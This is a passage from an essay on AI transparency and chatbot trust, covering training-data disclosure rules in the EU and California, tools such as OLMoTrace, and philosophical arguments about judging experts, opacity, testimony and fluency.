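Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The first score was for Llama 2 and the second for Llama 4, both models whose weights anyone could download. Some of the fall must come from the stricter indicators, but Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4. It had listed the kinds of request Llama 2 should handle with care or refuse, including unqualified medical advice, but made no similar disclosure for Llama 4. It also stopped describing its stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples.

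Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company with an open-weight model is also transparent about its practices. On its transparency index, companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 and the rest 35, but without IBM the open-weight average drops to 39. Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72, more than twice as much as Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Anyone who downloads Llama 4 can examine its billions of weights, but Meta has explained less about how it produced them than it did for Llama 2.

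### The European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used to train it. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before that date. The Act scheduled fines to begin on 2 August 2026, at up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the fines were due to begin.

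Companies fill in a standard form, which the European Commission introduced as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that companies collecting text from the web must list the top 10% of the internet domains they used, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller firms may stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. But companies have to list private datasets they obtained without a commercial licence from the rightsholders only if the use of those datasets is already public knowledge.

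The form is mainly for people who own copyright. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary will help rightsholders assess what content a company used and whether it respected the legal conditions for doing so. The form doesn't require any test results, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot gives correct answers.

Article 50 of the Act adds a simpler duty. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The rule protects someone who might mistake an airline's chatbot for an employee, but it does little for ChatGPT users, who already know they are using an AI and can still trust it too much.

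California's AB 2013, a law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material.

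xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that the state would be taking its trade secrets. Even a partial account of its sources, in its view, could show rivals what data to collect. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard arguments on that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty still applies.

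California replies that the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias or limitations. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law on similar grounds in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that transparency helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. But the state also insists that it wants only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. This is in tension with the claim that the summaries are useful, because a description too general to help a competitor will probably also be too general to help someone looking for the model's weak points.

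The early filings suggest that companies have chosen to describe their training data in general terms. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad summaries that fall well short of identifying particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs, and its description of the data would fit almost any large chatbot. OpenAI gives the amount as "trillions of tokens" and the sources as public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data generated by AI models).

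### What a user could learn from OpenAI's filing

The European filings are longer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model went on sale in Europe, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In the box for the most relevant internet domains, it lists kinds of site, starting with "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", but names no domains, which is hard to reconcile with the top-10% rule.

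Other answers are similarly evasive. When the form asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no. It dates its web crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and doesn't explain whose crawling that was. In California, it said it began collecting data in about 2018.

Suppose a user in Malta wants to ask GPT-6 Astra, in Maltese, about the maximum dose of a painkiller. She can learn from the summary that the training data end no later than 6 August 2026, so the model can't have learned from them about a safety warning issued after that date, although it might find one through a web search. This is useful and takes no expertise to understand. The summary also describes the data as having "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. The second phrase covers German as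 well as Maltese, so she can't tell how much of the text is in Maltese. She also can't find out how much of the text concerned medicine or how much of that was reliable.

In the part of the filing on synthetic data, OpenAI comes closest to admitting a weakness. It used other models to produce extra material for "domains, languages, tasks, or formats where specialized training data is comparatively scarce". OpenAI does not list those domains and languages, though such a list would be one of the most useful things in the filing.

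A complete list of web domains would not tell her how well the model performs either. OpenAI filtered its sources for quality and safety, so a site that supplied a lot of raw text may have contributed little to the final training data. Later training can also make up for a lack of data in one subject, or make the model overconfident in another. She would learn far more from a table of error rates on medical questions in Maltese, which neither law requires.

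She also can't check that the filing is accurate. Copyright lawsuits show how difficult this is even for people with lawyers. In one, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. In September 2026 the judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", as quoted in Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

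### What fully open models add

Fully open models are the exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It gives the Swiss model family Apertus as a counterexample. The transparency index now covers only companies that have recently released a model, so it misses some of the best cases, such as StarCoder, whose developers in 2024 earned all 32 points then available for disclosing what goes into a model.

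Developers can disclose much more, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. The model's main pretraining mix contains almost 6 trillion tokens. About 76% of them come from web pages, 14% from scientific PDFs and 7% from code, while Wikipedia and its textbook project supply less than 0.1%. Anyone can download the text and search it for the name of a drug. Researchers can also search it for questions from a medical exam and exclude any they find before scoring the model. No company in the 2025 index had disclosed this kind of overlap check.

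Ai2 also offers a tool that searches the training text for the user. Jiacheng Liu, Taylor Blanton and colleagues describe it in *OLMoTrace* (2025). When the model has written an answer, the tool looks for every stretch of it that occurs word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest stretch wherever matches overlap. It discards most of the commonplace ones by estimating how likely each stretch would be if its words occurred independently:

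p(span) = p(w₁) × p(w₂) × … × p(wₙ),

where p(wᵢ) is how frequently the i-th token occurs in the training data. Long stretches with rare words have the lowest values, and the tool keeps these. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each one and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes a few seconds.

A match proves that the words were in the training data. If the model writes that adults may take six grams of a painkiller a day, and the tool finds the same phrase in an old forum post, the user has good reason to look for a better source. But the post may not have caused the answer, since the model might have written the same thing without it, because of a hundred similar posts in slightly different words. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

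To show that a document *d* affected an answer, someone would have to train the model again without it and calculate

log p(answer, trained with *d*) − log p(answer, trained without *d*).

A result well above zero would mean that *d* had made the answer more likely. Repeating pretraining for every suspicious document is impractical, so researchers estimate the difference using influence functions. Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the answer's theme but not its wording, so a search for identical words would miss many of them.

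If the tool finds no match, the model may have reworded a well-documented fact rather than made the answer up. Even a matching source may be wrong. But the tool gives users a place to start checking, which is much more than users of a closed model get.

### Who reads the documentation

Hardly any chatbot users will read a training-data summary, let alone search 6 trillion tokens. Critics can fairly object that documentation serves experts and regulators, whom users must then trust instead of the chatbot. The index offers some support for this objection, since its top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers are better able than ordinary consumers to use the information, because businesses take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product.

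The team's own searches show how hard it is to find this information. For the six companies that filed no report, the team and the AI agent searched separately. On average, the agent found relevant material that the experts had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the experts found material that the agent had missed on eight. The agent also returned passages that only looked relevant, which someone with specialist knowledge had to remove. Since experts who work on this for weeks overlook so much, an ordinary user is unlikely to piece the information together from a company's website.

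Still, the objection would count against almost everything people reasonably rely on. Few people read the laboratory reports on their tap water, but they have better grounds for drinking it if independent inspectors test it than if only the water company vouches for it, because the inspectors might find a problem and make it public. Documentation can help chatbot users in the same indirect way, whatever philosophers conclude about when a layperson may defer to an expert. For this to work, experts must be able to check the company's claims, and their findings must reach users in a form users can apply.

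Experts, too, currently have to rely mostly on what companies say. They could repeat the capability tests of only two of the 13 companies in the index. Only IBM lets outsiders such as auditors inspect its training data. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports in 2025, and only 30% agreed, down from 74% the year before. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another because its team was too busy.

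A transparency ranking can also mislead the people it is supposed to protect. IBM's 95 points were for disclosure, so they give a user no better reason to believe its model's medical advice than a confident tone would. She would benefit from a card like the one for the smile detector, with error rates on questions like hers, measured by testers who don't work for the company.

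## The philosophical argument about hidden data and workings

A user who doesn't know a chatbot's error rates must judge its reliability some other way. People have the same difficulty with doctors, engineers and climate scientists, whose work they usually can't check, and philosophers have studied how people decide which experts to trust. Heersmink and colleagues argue that the usual methods work badly for chatbots, because companies hide the training data and nobody can fully explain the answers.

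### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in a wall. One engineer tells her that the house is sinking, and another tells her that the plaster has shrunk. She doesn't know enough to settle the matter herself. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that even if she lacks the engineers' reasons, she may have reasons of her own for thinking that one of them is better informed. She can look for them in five places:

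- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. An ordinary person in 2000 could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether it happens. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right must have some knowledge or method that other people lack, because nobody could guess them all. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repaired unit blows cold air. Goldman admits that novices often can't get this evidence. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's past work.

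### From experts to chatbots

Heersmink and colleagues carry this over to chatbots. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Someone who can't check an answer herself needs evidence that its source is reliable on that kind of question.
2. With human experts, laypeople can often get such evidence from the places on Goldman's list.
3. A chatbot stands in for an expert, so its users need similar evidence.
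4. Data opacity and algorithmic opacity make most of this evidence hard to get or hard to interpret.
5. Users therefore find it difficult to match their trust to the chatbot's reliability, and may trust it without good grounds.

Step 3 relies on an idea from the philosopher Thomas Simpson, who in 2012 described search engines as "surrogate experts". A surrogate expert can lead people to what real experts have said, though it can't vouch for a claim as a person can. Search engines do this by sending people to pages that somebody wrote. The description fits the ChatGPT of 2023 less well, because it produced summaries with no author and no links, so users had no way to get from them to the experts.

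Step 5 is about whether users have grounds for trust. It doesn't establish that many people trust chatbots too much, since a user who lacks evidence might just as well be too suspicious. To explain why people would trust chatbots too much rather than too little, Heersmink and colleagues need their other argument, that a chatbot's conversational manner makes its answers look like testimony.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Heersmink and colleagues defend it for track records, expert appraisals and biases, but they say little about arguments and agreement, which opacity affects in different ways.

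### Arguments and agreement

A novice who can follow an expert's argument and has reason to accept its premises can accept the conclusion without trusting the expert. She can accept a chatbot's proof in the same way.

More often, the novice can't assess the premises and has to judge the experts by how they argue. If one engineer answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are much poorer evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to almost any objection, whether or not its original answer was right, so users learn very little from how it argues. Algorithmic opacity adds to the problem, because the reasoning a chatbot displays may differ from the process that led to its answer.

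Agreement between experts is informative only if they would not all make the same mistake. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let A and B be the events that two sources endorse it. The evidence multiplies the odds in favour of H by

[P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A and H) / P(B | A and not H)].

Suppose a user initially thinks a claim H is as likely to be true as false. Each of two chatbots endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. The first endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so she should be 80% confident. If the chatbots make their errors independently, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and she should be 94% confident. But if the second chatbot endorses whatever the first does, its endorsement doesn't change the odds, and she should stay at 80%. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating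 reflector". Examples include a guru's devoted followers and people who repeat a rumour.

Two chatbots may agree because both learned from the same mistaken web pages. Users can't rule this out if the companies keep their training data secret. Outsiders could estimate the overlap by giving both chatbots the same questions and counting shared errors, but they would have to do this for each subject and again for new models. This is at least as strong an example of hidden data depriving users of useful information as the ones Heersmink and colleagues discuss.

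### Appraisals and the responsibility gap

Patients rarely test a surgeon's knowledge, because a medical school and a licensing board have already done so. Grindrod (2019) argues in *Computational beliefs* that people who rely on machine learning have less of this support. Suppose a driver asks a colleague whether the King's Road is clear, and the colleague wrongly says it is. The driver can blame the colleague for a careless or dishonest answer. If Google Maps wrongly shows the road as clear, he gets home just as late but can't blame anyone in the same way. Although he chose to consult the app and engineers built it, no person told him that the road was clear.

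Nobody is answerable for a thermometer's individual readings either, but some people understand how thermometers work, and users can consult them when a reading looks wrong. Grindrod argues that a learning algorithm removes this fallback too, since nobody in the community understands exactly how it reached its result. Grindrod uses "epistemic responsibility gap" mainly for the lack of anyone answerable for the output, while Heersmink and colleagues use it for the lack of experts who can vouch for the system. A pharmacist can confirm a chatbot's answer about one dose, and AI researchers can describe when models tend to make things up, but nobody can give a general assurance that the chatbot is working correctly.

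Sparrow and colleagues (2025) draw a related conclusion in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that because machines can't be responsible for their actions, nobody can hold them to account for the quality of what they assert.

But a user can have evidence that a source is reliable even if there is no one to blame when it is wrong. Grindrod thinks the driver can be justified in believing Google Maps if he has a positive reason to consider it reliable. The app may have been right on his earlier trips, or a friend he trusts may have recommended it. Grindrod contrasts this with an app of unknown origin that appears on a philosopher's phone and displays a message that someone in California has read his paper. The philosopher has no reason to believe it. Most chatbots are more like Google Maps, since their makers are well known and their users have some experience of them. So the responsibility gap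 may explain why users have less recourse when a chatbot is wrong, but it doesn't make their trust unwarranted.

### Track records and the tenant's question

By 2023 ChatGPT had passed exams in law and medicine. Heersmink and colleagues accept that this was impressive, but doubt that it is good evidence of how well ChatGPT answers other questions. A model is likely to do best on subjects that its training data covered well, and users don't know which subjects those are.

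Suppose Dana rents a flat in a small town and asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. Thousands of web pages explain the national rule. Her town has its own ordinance, which only a few pages mention. The chatbot gets 97% of questions about national rules right, but only 55% of those about local ones. Testers give it 1,000 questions, of which 900 concern national rules and 100 concern local ones:

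| | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | 900 | 873 | 27 |
| Local rules | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 928 | 72 |

Dana reads that the chatbot is right about 93% of the time and trusts its answer to that degree. But her question depends on the ordinance, so the accuracy rate that applies is 55%. She can't tell, because she doesn't know the ordinance exists and the chatbot sounds equally confident on both kinds of question. It may well give her the national figure, since language models tend to favour words that were common in their training data.

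Users who can tell the two kinds of question apart can catch many more errors with the same amount of checking. If a tenants' advice group used the chatbot for the same 1,000 questions and had time to check 100 answers, knowing which questions were local would let it check those and catch 45 of the 72 errors. Checking 100 answers at random would catch about seven.

This supports step 4, but it also shows that training data are only one way to supply the missing evidence. If Dana could search the data, she might find almost nothing about her town, but only if she thought to look. An expert could use the data to predict weak areas and then test them. As with the painkiller question in Maltese, separate accuracy figures would help more than the data themselves, and the company could publish them without revealing any of its sources. Heersmink and colleagues are right that she lacks evidence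 she needs, but they put too much of the blame on secrecy about training data and too little on the absence of detailed test results.

### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson who knows who funded a study can take this into account without understanding oncology. Biases that run through a whole field are harder for outsiders to notice, because every expert they consult may share them.

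ChatGPT users can easily see that OpenAI has a commercial interest in their continued use. Biases from the training data are more like those of a whole field. Heersmink and colleagues give the example of a model that associates women with domestic roles and men with professional ones. Such a model may give a slanted picture without stating anything false. Without access to the training data, users can't tell which viewpoints dominate it. Because of algorithmic opacity, they also can't tell which biases later training removed.

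Outsiders can still find some biases by experiment. For example, they can ask for career advice for a woman and then for a man with the same qualifications, and compare the answers over many trials. Such tests only reveal biases that someone thought to look for, whereas a person who could inspect the data might find others by accident.

### Signalling limits

Heersmink and colleagues also draw on Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy system must signal where its competence ends. They conclude that opacity makes the chatbot itself less trustworthy if it prevents users from seeing those limits, even if every answer stays the same.

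This conclusion usefully shifts some of the responsibility from users to developers, but it gives less support to the demand for open training data. A pharmacist can signal her limits by sending a customer to a doctor, without sharing her university notes. Similarly, a chatbot that reliably told Dana to check for local rules would satisfy Jones's condition on that subject even if its training data stayed secret.

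### Human minds are opaque too

Nobody can explain why the neurons in a doctor's brain led to one diagnosis and not another, yet patients reasonably trust doctors. Heersmink and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that human experts are opaque too, but that laypeople overcome this with the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. They argue that this evidence is much harder to get for chatbots.

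People also know from experience which human abilities go together. A person who can pass exams in law and medicine will rarely misdate the Mona Lisa by three centuries. In 2023, ChatGPT passed such exams and made that mistake. Its success on hard questions was a poor guide to its success on easy ones, so users could not judge its untested abilities from the ones they had seen, as they would with a person.

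The objection does succeed against anyone who demands a full explanation of each answer before trusting a chatbot, because patients don't demand this of doctors. Algorithmic opacity matters to the argument only where it deprives people of evidence about reliability, for example by making it harder for experts to predict when the system will fail.

### Reliability without understanding

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend trust in opaque processes. Their subject is computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a scientist to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time. They take the basic idea from an earlier theory of Goldman's, along with his example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable,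 a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Goldman's original theory requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to show that it is, and to defend their methods for showing it. They describe four sources of support. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can compare models built in different ways, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, which agreed closely on when infections would peak but differed by 5–10% in the share of people affected. They can also point to the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and to the knowledge of the experts who built the model.

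Doctors recommended aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked, and they were right to, because they could see that it relieved pain. If people can judge a chatbot by its results in the same way, they can satisfy step 1 of the opacity argument without any transparency.

However, a chatbot is harder to judge than aspirin because the company may change it without notice. Durán and Formanek assume that researchers stop adjusting a simulation at some point.

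It is also unclear which process has to be reliable, which philosophers call the generality problem. Dana's answer came from a process that is right 93% of the time if the process covers all of the chatbot's answers, but 55% of the time if it covers only answers about local rules. Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. One example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, though reports later suggested that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its results matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement.

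Durán also denies that accuracy is enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups. Durán argues that the score gives no reason to believe a man is a criminal because of his face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the program ignored, and developers can produce high scores by choosing suitable data and settings. So Durán looks for further signs of reliability, including how developers collected and curated the data, whether the system fits established knowledge, and whether other researchers have tested it and replicated the results.

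Outsiders can't examine how the developer of a closed model collected and curated its data. Durán offers computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency about an algorithm's inner workings, but it gives a reason for transparency about data. That reason is not decisive, because Durán treats no single sign of reliability as essential, so a closed model could still qualify as reliable based on the others.

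Duede, who writes about deep learning in science, argues that neither the technique's general success nor a particular model's past accuracy can by itself justify believing that the model is reliable. That seems too strict for narrow tasks. If an unchanged model had read 100,000 X-rays from one hospital's scanner almost without error, it would be odd to give that record no weight when the model read the next one. Duede's argument is more plausible for a chatbot, because a user's next question may be unlike anything in the tests.

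### Checking the answers

Heersmink and colleagues concede that users can compare an answer with what they already know and with other sources, however opaque the chatbot is. This concession is important because a user who finds the answer in a good reference book has excellent grounds for believing it, without knowing anything about the training data.

Checking has limits, though. Comparing an answer with one's own knowledge is least useful on unfamiliar topics, and Dana would see nothing odd in the national figure. Another source may not be independent, since a web page may contain the same mistake that the model learned, or a chatbot may have written the page. And a person who checks every answer isn't really trusting the chatbot.

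Most people could check only a sample of a chatbot's answers, which would give them a small track record of their own. Suppose Dana checks 20 answers and finds them all correct. A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time would pass this test about once in 20 attempts, so she can be fairly confident that her chatbot's error rate is no higher than that. This assumes that her later questions resemble the first 20. If the 20 were all about national law, she has learned almost nothing about how the chatbot handles local rules.

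### What has changed since 2023

When Heersmink and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT could not search the web and gave no sources, and Bard only sometimes linked to pages. They concluded that users could not track down and evaluate the sources, unlike Wikipedia readers, who can follow its citations.

That premise no longer holds when a chatbot searches the web and links to the pages it used. Dana can open the town's own page on rents, see who published it and judge the publisher by the methods on Goldman's list. The link also partly fills the responsibility gap, because the town is answerable for its page, though nobody is answerable in the same way for the chatbot's summary of it. The premise still holds for answers the model writes without searching, and for any claims without a link.

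Web search also weakens the connection between training data and reliability. A model that learned almost nothing about Dana's town may still find the ordinance online, so a complete list of its training data would reveal less about its weak points than it would have in 2023. But search also introduces a new kind of opacity, since Dana usually can't tell why the chatbot used these pages and ignored others.

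Public track records are also longer. ChatGPT has been available for four years, and researchers have tested it on many subjects. Experiments would be needed to show whether people use such records. Much of the record belongs to models that OpenAI has since replaced, but it still has some value. Goldman points out that people trained by proven experts probably have similar abilities. Likewise, if a company has produced several good models, people have some reason to expect the next one to be good, but much less reason to expect it to have the same weaknesses as the last.

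Other premises have held up better. Companies with closed models still keep most of their training data secret and score poorly on transparency. Researchers can use a model's internal workings to explain some individual answers, but no expert can yet vouch for a chatbot's answers in general.

### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Some philosophers would object to all talk of trusting a chatbot. They distinguish trust from mere reliance, which is depending on something in any way at all. A driver whose car breaks down may be furious, but it would be strange to feel betrayed by the car. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the distinction with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Someone who counts on a colleague for lunch, although the colleague never agreed to provide it, only relies on the colleague. If they regularly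 eat together and have talked about the next day's lunch, the colleague may have made a commitment. It then makes sense to speak of trust, and to expect an apology if no lunch appears.

Hawley holds that trust involves relying on someone to keep a commitment. Heersmink and colleagues cite Hawley for the idea that people expect competence from those they trust, but they don't adopt the commitment condition. If they did, they would have to conclude that trusting a chatbot is always a mistake, however accurate it is and however much of its training data is published, because software doesn't make commitments.

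Simion and Kelp (2023) avoid this result in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* by deriving a machine's obligations from its function. According to Choi's summary in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, they hold that an AI is trustworthy at a task if it has an obligation to do the task and a strong enough disposition to do it. The obligation can come from what its makers designed it to do or from its etiological function, roughly the useful effect that explains why the thing still exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A navigation app is for finding routes, so it is trustworthy if it dependably finds them.

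A chatbot's function is harder to identify. A confident falsehood is a failure if the chatbot's function is to give true answers, but might be a success if its function is to keep people talking. Heersmink and colleagues assume that it functions as a surrogate expert, which matches how many people use it. A developer's published specification is some evidence of what it designed the chatbot to do, but the product may survive in the market for other reasons.

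The opacity argument doesn't depend on whether we call Dana's attitude trust or reliance. It concerns people's willingness to accept a chatbot's answers as true, and she is overconfident about her rent either way. The dispute matters more for deciding whom users should hold to account. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Companies, unlike chatbots, can make commitments and break them. If part of a user's trust is in OpenAI or Google, she needs evidence about the company as well as the model, and a company that won't disclose its training data gives her less of it.

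## The philosophical argument about conversation and testimony

Heersmink and colleagues think many users trust chatbots without evidence that the chatbots are reliable, and they attribute this trust to the experience of using one. Hardly anyone can see how a chatbot works, but almost anyone can use it without effort, and it writes the way people talk. They argue that users therefore treat its answers as a person's testimony and skip the checks they ought to make.

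### Tools that drop out of attention

The argument begins with Martin Heidegger's example of an experienced carpenter, who attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer. Philosophers of technology call such a tool transparent in use. If the hammer breaks, the carpenter has to stop and look at it. Similarly, people using a computer mouse watch the cursor and forget the mouse until its battery dies.

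"Transparent" here describes a tool that people use without noticing it. This is almost the reverse of its usual meaning, in which a transparent company lets people look into its model.

Users need little practice before they stop noticing a chat window, because it is not much more than a text box. The answers are also easy to read, which Heersmink and colleagues call informational transparency. If an answer is too hard to understand, the user can ask for a simpler one. Users then settle into a flow in which they think only about the task and may lose track of time.

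The other half of the account comes from the philosopher Don Ihde, who noticed that people relate to some machines as a "quasi-other", something more than an object but less than an animal or a person. Chatbots encourage this by using "I", referring back to earlier remarks and responding to objections. In 2023, ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, as if someone were typing, and Bard's appeared after a pause that could be mistaken for thinking.

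These two ideas are compatible if they apply to different things, though they seem to conflict because people stop noticing a hammer as they use it but pay attention to a quasi-other. During a phone call, for example, the caller forgets the phone and attends to the friend. But then the comparison with a hammer explains only why users stop thinking about the software, and the idea of a quasi-other has to explain why they believe what they read.

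The comparison with the hammer also fails when something goes wrong. A carpenter notices at once if the head flies off, but when ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1815, the sentence read as smoothly as a correct one. Someone who knew that Leonardo died in 1519 would notice the error and might doubt the earlier answers too, while anyone else would read on. Heersmink and colleagues say that a user who doesn't know the subject cannot detect such an error. That is true if the user only reads the answer, but a web search could have revealed the mistake, since the first ten results of their own search all gave the right date. However, nothing in the answer gave the reader a reason to search.

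When a user notices a mistake, a chatbot can apologize and continue the conversation without giving the user any better reason to expect its next answer to be right. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who complained to Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot expressed regret before it had any information about the question, and added, "Your trust is important to me". The paper compares such apologies to the recorded one that a bank plays to callers on hold.

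### Two views of testimony

When a student says that she is from Vermont, her teacher normally believes her, assuming that she knows where she is from and is being sincere. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus contrasts a similar example with a chatbot's output. He holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they can't know anything or be sincere. Heersmink and colleagues likewise hold that chatbot answers look like testimony but are not.

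Philosophers disagree about why the teacher may believe the student. According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), the dispute is over whether beliefs based on testimony are justified by default. Non-reductionists think they are. Tyler Burge's version has three steps:

1. If a statement is intelligible and someone presents it as true, this indicates a rational source.
2. A rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth.
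3. So a hearer may accept the statement unless there is reason to doubt it.

A tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station doesn't have to investigate the stranger first. Reductionists deny that the tourist can simply trust the answer by default. They think the tourist needs positive reasons, though these may be modest, such as long experience that local people usually give correct directions.

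Heersmink and colleagues think chatbots cause trouble on both views, so they don't take sides. On Burge's view, the user reads an intelligible statement in a confident tone and treats it as she would a stranger's directions. But the text has no rational source, so its intelligibility is not the sign of truth that Burge took it to be.

But they put this awkwardly when they write that on Burge's view intelligible output gives users "some warrant" for believing it. If so, the users' trust is not wholly unwarranted. It would suit their argument better to say that Burge's principle doesn't cover text without a rational source, and that a reader can't tell from the text whether it has one. They also concede that a user who knows that chatbots make things up has a reason for doubt, which cancels the default warrant. This exception may now apply to many people. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025),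 in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, report that students know chatbots produce false statements, but generally not how often.

A reductionist user wants positive reasons to trust a chatbot's answer, and may think she has found them because the answer is smooth, confident, consistent and articulate. These qualities would be some evidence of knowledge in a person, but in a chatbot they can mislead her even though she has followed the reductionist's advice.

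### How much fluency reveals

Someone who can write like a physicist probably knows some physics, because the style takes years to acquire. Magnus counts this as a reason to believe such a writer. The strength of that reason depends on how much more often knowledgeable people write that way than ignorant ones. Suppose 80% of people who know the answer to a physics question can explain it fluently, and 10% of those who don't know can give an equally fluent wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, a fluent explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.8/0.1 = 8. A reader who started at even odds should then be about 89% confident in the answer.

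Suppose a chatbot is fluent in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. Fluency then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so a reader who starts at 50% confidence should stay at roughly 50%. If she judges the chatbot's fluency by what she has learned from people, she will be 89% confident.

Fluency is nearly useless for telling one chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. It is somewhat better for comparing chatbots, since a program that can't write a coherent paragraph is unlikely to be good at tax law. A person who believes every fluent answer from a good chatbot will usually be right, because most of its answers are right. Heersmink and colleagues mention this frequent accuracy as another cause of trust. It is also a good reason for trust, unlike the smooth interface and the word "I", provided the user has some evidence that the chatbot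 is accurate on questions like hers.

### Seeing a mind behind the words

Joseph Weizenbaum drew a similar lesson from his chatbot ELIZA in 1966. It showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and "hence perhaps of judgment deserving credibility", and he saw a danger in that. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

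One explanation goes back to human evolution. Suppose an early human hears a rustle in the grass, which may be a lion or only the wind. If *p* is the probability of a lion, *L* the cost of ignoring a real one and *c* the cost of running away for nothing, it pays to run whenever

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If *L* is a thousand times *c*, running is the better choice even when the chance of a lion is only about one in a thousand. Evolution may therefore have favoured people who detected agents too readily. Reinecke and colleagues think this tendency helps explain why people see minds in chatbots.

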